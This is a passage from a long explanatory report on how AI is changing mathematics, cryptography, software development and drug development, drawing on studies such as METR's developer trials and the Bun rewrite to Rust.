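From then on the staff worked mostly as managers. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, switched them to a newer version of the model, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on. OpenAI does not report that its staff supplied any mathematical ideas. But the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which gave them a great deal of published human mathematics to draw on.

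Their solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching thin and speeding up as it shrinks. The hard part was making the enormous terms in the equations cancel precisely enough to keep the force applied to the fluid smooth and the energy finite. The agents finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. OpenAI announced the result on September 8.

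Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would put in 880,000 hours, or 440 working years. The true total is lower because many agents joined late, but OpenAI could still do decades of work in days by running copies in parallel. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost "millions of dollars", so computing power was the main thing OpenAI had to ration.

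The checking may have been as big a change as the proof. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) starts from a rule of thumb that putting one textbook page into Lean by hand takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper would have taken 132,800 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the comparison is between human labour and elapsed time on an unknown number of chips. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the job would have taken one person more than six years.

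### Proved, but not understood

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, which no one could read through. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after confirming four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
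- The code compiles, which dozens of people tried.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step is valid, according to several checking programs written in different programming languages.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged most of these checks on the day of release. One program checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes. The first step, confirming that the Lean statement matches the hypothesis, still needs human judgement. It was quick here only because the definitions were already in Lean. In a newer subject without those definitions, a computer could certify a proof of the wrong statement.

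That speed is unusual compared with work on a proof written without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared his draft, which is more than 900 pages long, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. He says it is unfinished and has problems, and the mathematicians are still working through it.

Mathematicians are now certain of much more than they understand. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A specialist who read 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years to finish it. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, one expert says that even Alpöge's short summary "reads like it was written by an insane person".

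An unexplained proof still has value because mathematicians can now rely on the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis, which they have worked out in hundreds of papers and books. But nearly all of them already believed the hypothesis. As Terence Tao of UCLA said in March, they prize the problem partly because a solution should require new mathematics or an unexpected connection between old areas. They get that benefit only when someone can explain the argument. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof a great deal, perhaps immediately.

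Taking time to explain a proof can also let a competitor get ahead. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved their Euler result on August 15, after about a year's work on an approach devised by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had a Lean check but wanted to publish a polished paper with it. Rumours of their work prompted OpenAI to start, and three weeks later its agents had solved the larger problem. The pair then published in a hurry. On November 20 they announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

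OpenAI recognises Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on the version of the Euler problem with an outside force. But the two had been putting their drafts into Codex, and Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI would not tell him whether it had trained its model on them. OpenAI later wrote that nobody had accessed specific user data, though it could not rule out that de-identified data from their sessions had helped improve its models. Mathematicians who fear their work will be used this way may avoid sharing their best ideas with the most capable AI tools.

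The profession has no settled way to give credit for such work. OpenAI signs its papers with the company's name, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, published in June, which reserves credit and responsibility for people. David Holmes, who helped write it, points out that authorship used to combine several roles, including having the idea, answering questions about it and being embarrassed by a mistake; an AI cannot fill all of them.

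Journals and preprint servers face a related problem, since about half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI and the real share is probably much higher. Hexagon, a new preprint server, makes a named person take responsibility for each paper and state how much of it they understand. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, notes the launch of Palomar, a registry of mathematics that Lean has verified. These are sensible ways to sort papers, but they don't give people more time to read them.

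Good questions may become scarce too. Apart from some of OpenAI's 706 results, people had posed the year's main problems long before and agreed that they were important. AI has found at least one worthwhile question by accident. Anthropic reports that an August result about the zeta function, the function in the Riemann hypothesis, was a by-product of asking Claude to prove the hypothesis. That is too little evidence to tell whether AI could supply new problems once mathematicians run out of famous ones.

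### Encryption, where the proof is the quick part

In cryptography, a mathematical result can create a practical problem. Much of today's encryption relies on the difficulty of calculations that a large quantum computer could do easily, so governments want to replace it with "post-quantum" systems. The American standards agency, NIST, has based its main replacements on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its ML-KEM standard lets two computers agree on a secret key, and its ML-DSA standard produces digital signatures.

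On November 30, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and one describes a new attack for quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group responded the same day in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic had shown the results to several of the group's members two weeks earlier.

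The attack matters because the work it requires grows relatively slowly as the lattice's components get larger. If an attack takes 2^*n* steps, where *n* measures the size of each component, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 squares the number of steps. The new attack's step count grows more like *n*^(log *n*). With logarithms to base 2, the same doubling raises it from 2^64 to 2^81, a factor of only about 130,000. These figures leave out the attack's huge fixed overhead. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the smallest versions of NIST's standards. Stronger versions also keep *n* at 256 and add more components, so the attacker doesn't benefit from the slower growth.

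The panel expects improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will threaten real systems. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less effort. It also wants users to choose the highest security level they can, combine systems based on different mathematics, and make each one easy to replace. NIST said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

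Separately, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that now protects the internet. They have not published the details. They had already told the American government, and on December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to switch faster.

| Date | Step |
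|---|---|
| December 2016 | NIST asks for candidate post-quantum systems |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic publishes its lattice results |
| January 1, 2027 | NSA deadline for new equipment in national security systems |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems |
| After 2030 | NIST's 2024 draft plan discourages the weaker versions of the old systems |
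| After 2035 | The same draft plan forbids the old systems altogether |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports the January deadline, which is part of a set of NSA requirements called CNSA 2.0. The last two dates apply to federal standards and come from a draft written before any of these discoveries.

More intelligence could shorten some of this. NIST spent nearly eight years choosing its standards, largely because cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. AI can make such attempts quickly, and the panel has asked AI companies to report which systems resisted them and how hard they tried. But owners will still have to replace equipment that cannot be secured, however good the mathematics becomes. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports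 the agency's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migrations to take several more years, so their new target suggests that some official schedules are slow by choice. But both companies run their own systems and have plenty of engineers, while hospitals and water companies have to wait for their suppliers. Until those migrations are finished, faster discovery mainly helps attackers, who can use a new weakness at once. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages that they may be able to read later.

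### Fields without a proof checker

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Williams thinks this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because Yudkowsky's prediction covers only what can be tested, and nobody has a program that tests wedding plans.

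The Riemann proof allows a small comparison between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Claude helped produce 17 million lines that passed every test, but the attempt to explain them, which no program could grade, failed badly. Both tasks concerned the same subject and were done within days or weeks of each other. This is only one case, though, and an exceptionally long proof may be hard for anyone to explain. OpenAI did manage to write up Navier–Stokes in 166 pages.

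Many questions outside mathematics have definite answers that are slow or expensive to get. Finding out whether a drug extends patients' lives, for example, takes a trial. The successes in mathematics suggest that AI could become very good at proposing such drugs, if it has enough past results to learn from. They give much less reason to expect that any particular drug could be tested quickly, because OpenAI's agents could discard a bad idea within minutes, while ruling out a bad drug in a trial takes much longer.

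## Software, where code arrives faster than products

Software resembles mathematics in that a computer can check much of the work. Developers can run thousands of automated tests in minutes. A proof is finished once it passes its checks, but someone still has to release a program, and people have to want to use it. AI has sped up coding much more than those later steps, so software shows how much a large gain at one step increases the output of finished products.

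### METR's attempts to time programmers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, and the developers overestimated its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. The result is now dated because it predates the coding agents that, by Karpathy's account, only began to work in December 2025.

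METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
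| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the newer results rules out an effect of zero. METR thinks both understate the gain, because some developers wouldn't join a study that took AI away for half of their tasks. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, which kept tenfold speed-ups out of the data.

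METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may explain some of the refusals. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Developers' reluctance to give up AI is weak evidence that it helps, because those in early 2025 liked it even though it slowed them down.

In METR's May 2026 survey, 349 technical workers reported median gains of 3x in their speed but no more than 2x in the value of their work. On one of the value questions, they recalled a gain of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. METR attributes the gap between speed and value to people choosing tasks that AI makes quick but that matter little to the project, such as building a data dashboard.

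Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value.

### A company that ordered twice the output

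Company records avoid the problem of asking people to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

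The company hit its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same that month. They estimated that AI use accounted for a gain of about 1.5x. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, so it could have come from better models, automated reviewers, or something unrelated to AI.

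Developers' output rose only about 12 percent when they first used AI, and rose more as they kept using it. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, though this may be because productive people use more AI. There is little sign that developers gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance.

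The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, and it used software to make up most of the difference.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A review with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but much weaker evidence against slow damage, such as code that in three years nobody at the company will understand well enough to change.

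He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry because the company was keen to use AI tools and did not limit spending on them.

### From lines of code to users

After a pull request is merged, more work remains before there is a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gain beyond merged pull requests, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier, and compared the two over the following 30 weeks. Their data cover three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task alone.

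| What the developer produces | Output with all three kinds of tool, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3x |

Developers often adopt a tool when they are about to get busy, which could inflate these figures. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Commits rose by 23 percent after developers adopted Docker, compared with 109 percent after they adopted agents that work alongside them. The release figure is less solid than the commit figure because it leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves, and varies a lot by tool. Users of Claude Code published 29 percent more releases, while the change for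 users of GitHub's and OpenAI's agents was close to zero.

The researchers also counted new apps. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But total use of each month's new releases in their first three months stayed flat or fell in all three stores. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

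Demirer and colleagues may go too far in concluding that the extra apps are mostly not reaching people, not even small groups with unusual tastes. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, a third more apps would still reach that threshold. The data also end in early 2026, so users have had little time to discover the new apps.

### Where a feature loses its speed

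Suppose a company wants its booking app to let friends split a bill. Someone has to decide the feature is worth building, and a developer has to code it. A colleague reviews the code, testers try the feature on real phones, and the company releases it. Customers then have to notice the new button and want to press it.

Some of the gain is lost at the start, if METR is right that people take on lower-value work when coding is easier. Coding speeds up the most, though the 17-fold rise in lines of code overstates the speedup because AI writes wordier code. Review then slows the work. At the company with the doubling target, pull requests written with AI took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than others of the same size.

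Many teams skip code review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Those from contributors who didn't own the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

The largest loss after coding comes between the pull request and the release. Developers open 2.5 times as many pull requests but publish only 1.3 times as many releases, so each release must contain nearly twice as many pull requests as before. Excluding pull requests that autonomous agents open, the increase is about 35 percent. Part of the apparent loss may therefore reflect larger releases. For example, a team that publishes once a month will show no increase in releases, however much more it puts into each one.

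The partial speed-up formula shows how small a part of the work coding would have to be to produce a 30 percent rise. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, then 1 / (1 − *f*) = 1.3, and coding was 23 percent of the work. If AI made coding only 2.8 times as fast, the figure for commits, the share comes out higher:

*f* = (1 − 1/1.3) / (1 − 1/2.8) ≈ 0.36

These percentages are only illustrative. Commit counts don't measure speed, and releases vary greatly in size. The formula also assumes that AI doesn't change any of the other steps, although agents already write tests and review code.

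Demirer and colleagues built a more detailed model, in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The model best fits the autocomplete results when the elasticity of substitution is 0.25, half the value that Benjamin Jones uses for research. At that setting, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10 percent. The agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20 percent, which under this model means they must also help with later stages.

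This estimate comes much closer to measuring how well AI's output substitutes for human effort than the estimates borrowed from factories and research teams, but it is still rough. The researchers fitted two numbers to five data points, all from a 2022 tool, and they describe the model as highly stylised.

### Rewriting a whole program in days

Some software projects have gone far faster than any of these averages. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, had 535,496 lines of code written in a language called Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of memory errors that the language Rust would catch automatically. In May 2026 he moved the whole program to Rust in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of Claude at once. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the work cost about $165,000 at list prices and would have taken three engineers who knew the code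 a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so he has an interest in making the project look good, but the code is public and other people's products run on it.

Sumner did not read all of the million new lines. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, seeing only the new code and looking for reasons it was wrong. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, and because it was written in TypeScript, it could test the Rust version in the same way as the old one. When Claude repeated a mistake, Sumner changed its instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

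The timings resemble those in Demirer's table. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the initial translation took about two days. Most of the remaining nine days went to getting the result to compile and pass its tests. Anthropic's Claude Code switched to the new version on June 17, five weeks after the merge. On July 19, eleven weeks after Sumner began, Willison (2026) noted that the Rust version of Bun was still available only as a prerelease. By then the team had found and fixed 19 bugs that the rewrite had introduced.

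GitHub also used AI agents to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust, about as many as Bun's, but took 14.5 weeks, roughly nine times as long. GitHub worked piece by piece, in 128 pull requests with human review, and kept publishing releases throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Human review probably accounts for some of the extra time, but not all of it, because the programs and the AI models also differed.

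Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI. Those headlines leave out the human review that InfoQ mentions.

The two projects avoided most of the steps that delay an ordinary feature. Nobody had to decide what to build, because the old program defined the right behaviour, and automated tests could catch most departures from it. One person led each project and could settle questions without a meeting. Existing users would get the new version as an update without choosing it.

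Old code is not always this easy for AI to work on. He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44 percent in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Adding a feature to an old program requires knowing why it works as it does, whereas AI can translate a program faithfully by copying its peculiarities without understanding them. The rewrites are therefore good evidence of how much AI can do when the goal is fixed, but weak evidence that it could have planned Bun.

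### Lasting limits, or the next steps to automate

One interpretation is that review and demand will keep limiting software. Someone has to answer for what a program does with customers' money or medical records, and that person can review only so much code. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can clear a slow step if that step doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Many approvals depend on such knowledge. Users' attention is even scarcer, because people have limited hours for apps and a better coding model doesn't give them more.

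So far, better tools have not increased the share of the gain in coding that reaches releases. Autocomplete raised commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent, so the rise in releases was 28 percent as large as the rise in commits. Agents that work alongside developers raised commits by 109 percent and releases by 20 percent, and the ratio fell to 19 percent.

The other reading is that these are the next steps to automate. Autocomplete helped only with typing, but today's agents open pull requests on their own and review other agents' work. The company with the doubling target went from mostly human to mostly automated review in under a year, and reverts did not grow as a share of its pull requests. On this view, most firms are still like the factory owners who bought a dynamo and kept the old building. They have given developers agents but kept approval rules and release schedules that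 suited a time when code was written more slowly.

The two field studies reach different conclusions about what drives the gains, which affects how long such a reorganisation would take. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the effect of Claude Code on early adopters rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. In the other study, He and colleagues found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after new models came out. Their evidence on new models is weak, since by 2026 hardly any developers at the company still worked without AI. If Demirer and colleagues are right, capability still limits the gains considerably, and each new model will help. If experience matters more, firms could gain a good deal from the models they already have, but only as fast as their staff learn to use them.

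Review looks like the more temporary of the two limits, because companies can see where work is waiting and are already finding ways around it. Limited demand looks more lasting, at least for consumer apps. But Demirer's data leave out software that companies write for themselves, and a program like that can pay for itself with only three users if it saves each of them a day a week. If review has been the main obstacle, releases should start to catch up with pull requests as more companies automate it. The app stores will instead keep adding apps while the total time people spend on new ones stays about the same if the obstacle is users' attention.

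## Drug development, where trials take years

Unlike a software company, which can release a program and fix it later, a drug company must first show that its product works and is safe, which means giving it to people and waiting. Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They test the best candidates in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials then check safety and dosage in a few dozen people, often healthy ones. Phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Finally, a regulator reviews the results.

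### Where the years go

The trial and review times in this table come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and cover 2011 to 2020. The pass rates come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* and cover 2014 to 2023. The discovery time is a rough range.

| Stage | Years for a successful drug | Share that pass | What it mostly waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
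| Discovery and animal tests | 3 to 5 | very few | Thinking and laboratory work |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 47% | Volunteers and the body's response |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 28% | Patients and the pace of the disease |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 55% | The same, with many more patients |
| Review | 1.3 | 92% | The regulator |

A drug entering phase 1 has a 6.7 percent chance of reaching the market, which is the product of the four pass rates. Three years earlier, the chance was 7.9 percent, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*. These figures count each pairing of a drug with a disease separately, so a drug tested against three diseases counts three times.

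Trials have not been getting faster. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an executive at the research company IQVIA, reports that clinical development took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months on average, up from 14.9. The gaps between trials also grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Reports and Publications*. The ten-year figure is poor evidence of AI's effect, since drugs that finished in 2025 typically entered trials around 2015. But enrolment and the gaps between trials both got longer, even though today's AI could in principle help shorten them.

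*Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* puts the cost of a new drug at more than $1 billion to $2 billion, about three-quarters of which is spent on candidates that fail.

### Earlier drugs or better ones

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, with three years of discovery, six of trials and one of review. If AI made discovery instant, the programme would take seven years. If AI instead raised the chance of success from 10 to 20 percent, each programme would still take ten years, but a company would need, on average, five programmes per approved drug rather than ten.

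If a company starts ten programmes a year, instant discovery would give it a first drug after seven years and another each year after that. With better choices, it would wait ten years and then get two drugs a year. Both approaches would have produced six drugs after 12 years, and better choices would lead from then on. Instant discovery could also let the company start more programmes, but each one would still need trials, which account for most of the cost.

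It also matters which trial the drugs get better at passing. A widely cited 2016 study by DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated that an average drug costs $25 million in phase 1, $59 million in phase 2 and $255 million in phase 3, in 2013 dollars. Combining those costs with Norstella's pass rates gives a rough idea of what each approval requires:

| | Phase 1 trials | Phase 2 trials | Phase 3 trials | Cost of trials |
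|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norstella's pass rates | 15 | 7.1 | 2 | $1.3 billion |
| Phase 1 pass rate rises to 75% | 9.4 | 7.1 | 2 | $1.16 billion |
| Phase 2 pass rate doubles to 56% | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2 | $0.9 billion |

So far, AI seems to have helped more drugs pass phase 1, which reduces only the number of phase 1 trials needed for each approved drug, and those are the cheapest trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed phase 1 over the latest three years, a substantially higher share than for similar programmes without AI. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2. The sample was small, and success rates across the industry did not change.

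*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises an earlier analysis that found the same pattern. Nearly 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, compared with 40 to 65 percent historically, but only about 40 percent passed phase 2, which is typical. The review also cites Bender and colleagues, who give AI less credit for the phase 1 results because most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and use familiar chemistry, which made their molecules less likely to cause safety problems in the first place.

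A company usually finds out in Phase 2 whether its drug's target matters in patients, and even a well-designed molecule fails if the target is wrong. *Six decades of evidence* attributes about 77 percent of reported clinical failures to biological factors. AI could help a great deal by choosing better targets. But it has to learn which targets matter from measurements in people, and for many diseases few such measurements exist. Much of the problem may therefore be Amodei's second limit, the need for data.

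### The AI-designed drugs furthest along

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the closest to market. Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. Nimbus designed it with Schrödinger, whose software predicts how tightly molecules bind. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* describes the design as AI-driven, but much of Schrödinger's software simulates physics, so how much AI contributed depends partly on what counts as AI.

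Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that 33 and 25 percent of patients taking zasocitinib in two phase 3 trials had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1 percent on placebo and 3 to 4 percent on apremilast, an older pill. In a third trial, zasocitinib cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients, while Sotyktu, a rival that acts on the same protein, cleared it in 14 percent. The FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Sotyktu had been on sale since 2022, so doctors already knew that the protein was a good target. Zasocitinib is therefore evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but not much evidence about whether they can find new targets.

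Rentosertib is a better test of that. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that finding the candidate took 18 months. The company then tested it in 71 patients for 12 weeks, mainly to check safety, and also measured how much air they could forcefully breathe out.

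| | Highest dose | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 18 | 17 |
| Average change in lung capacity | +98.4 ml | −20.3 ml |
| 95% confidence interval | +10.9 to +185.9 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml |
| Patients with serious adverse events | 7 | 3 |

A gain is encouraging in a disease where existing drugs only slow the decline. But the two intervals overlap, and a rough calculation from them puts the difference at 119 ml, with a 95 percent range that just includes zero. Liver toxicity was one of the most common reasons patients stopped treatment. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, treats the trial as having settled whether AI can identify a target and design a molecule for it. That seems premature after 12 weeks in so few people.

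The phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer. It will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks and measure how fast their lung function declines. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had received a dose, 15 months after the earlier results appeared in a journal. That gap was nearly as long as the company had needed to find the drug. If enrolment takes the average 16.3 months, the last patient will finish treatment in early 2029.

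Other drugs from AI companies have failed in phase 2, the stage where drugs usually fail. BenevolentAI used AI to find the target for BEN-2293, an eczema treatment that did not relieve itching or inflammation in a phase 2a trial in 2023. Recursion's REC-994 is a more relevant warning about rentosertib. Recursion's software identified REC-994, an existing compound, as a treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. The drug met its safety goal in a phase 2 trial of 62 patients, and brain scans suggested a benefit. Longer follow-up did not confirm that benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

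### A vaccine in eleven months

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that much of the usual delay is avoidable. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine on January 13, 2020, days after the virus's genome was published. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16, phase 3 began on July 27, and the FDA authorised emergency use on December 18, 340 days after the design was ready. Designing the vaccine instantly would therefore have saved almost no time. But the quick design depended on years of earlier thinking by researchers who studied MERS, a related virus, and had worked out how to hold the spike protein in the right shape.

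Companies saved time mainly by running steps in parallel. Moderna tested its vaccine in monkeys while the first human trial was under way, and phase 3 started before phase 2 had finished. Factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators examined data as it came in.

Working in parallel is expensive because a failure at one stage wastes the work already started on others. The US government committed more than $10 billion to development and advance orders, which moved much of that risk from companies to taxpayers. Money and public interest also sped up recruitment, and Moderna enrolled 30,000 people in about three months.

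Regulators relaxed some requirements but still demanded large randomised trials. They allowed the first human tests to begin before the usual animal studies of effectiveness were complete. For emergency use, the FDA accepted a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. It fully approved the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in August 2021, based on longer follow-up.

Moderna's two doses still had to be four weeks apart, and immunity took time to build. The trials also had to continue until enough people caught Covid. Pfizer's final analysis compared 162 cases in the placebo group with 8 in the vaccine group, among roughly 44,000 participants. Infections were rising that autumn, so the answer came sooner than it would have in a quiet season. Even trials of that size were too small to reveal the rare heart inflammation that doctors later found, mostly in young men, after millions of people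 had been vaccinated.

Vaccines against a spreading virus are unusually quick to test because almost any healthy adult can volunteer and infections show up within weeks. Researchers testing a drug for pulmonary fibrosis have to find patients with an uncommon disease and monitor their lungs for months. Weak vaccine candidates also failed despite the urgency. Merck abandoned both of its Covid vaccines in January 2021 because they produced poor immune responses, and four decades of work have still not produced an approved HIV vaccine.

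The pandemic showed that the time between trials, and much of the time spent recruiting, depends on money and organisation. AI may help shorten both. In Applied Clinical Trials, an IQVIA executive suggests using it to find patients and to prepare the next trial before the current one ends, though IQVIA sells trial services and has a commercial interest in the idea. But a company developing an ordinary drug may still choose to wait, because starting phase 3 early means paying for it before knowing whether phase 2 has worked.

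### What regulators have changed

The FDA has altered several parts of the process since the start of 2025:

- **Animal tests.** Congress had removed the legal requirement for them in 2022. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. Draft guidance that December would let many antibody makers shorten or skip six-month toxicity tests in monkeys.
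- **Evidence from computers.** Draft guidance in January 2025 described how a company should show that an AI model is credible enough for a particular decision. In December the agency qualified its first AI tool for drug trials, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies.
- **Trial design.** In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian statistics, which let a trial formally build on earlier evidence. The following month its leaders said that one main trial with supporting evidence, instead of two, would be the default for approval.
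- **Review.** A voucher scheme announced in June 2025 promises decisions in one to two months on drugs that serve national priorities.

Japan's drug regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer, as Roland notes, and published a plan for using AI in its own work.

Cutting review from 1.3 years to two months would save about 11 percent of the 10.5 years from first human trial to approval. Dropping a six-month monkey study would save half a year at most, and often less, because companies can run such studies alongside early human trials.

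Replacing animal tests would matter more if the replacements were better at predicting which drugs will fail in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* found that only three of 83 drug therapies studied in small rodents with acute injuries had led to a new kind of approved drug for the same injury. *Need for NAMs*, a review of clinical failure rates since 1963, argues for methods based more closely on human biology, such as tissue grown on chips. A critic, Groenen, objected that persistent failure does not prove animal models are the main cause, since companies also make poor decisions about which trials to run and how. *Six decades of evidence*, the reviewers' reply to Groenen, denies blaming a single cause and calls for new methods to be held to high standards as well.

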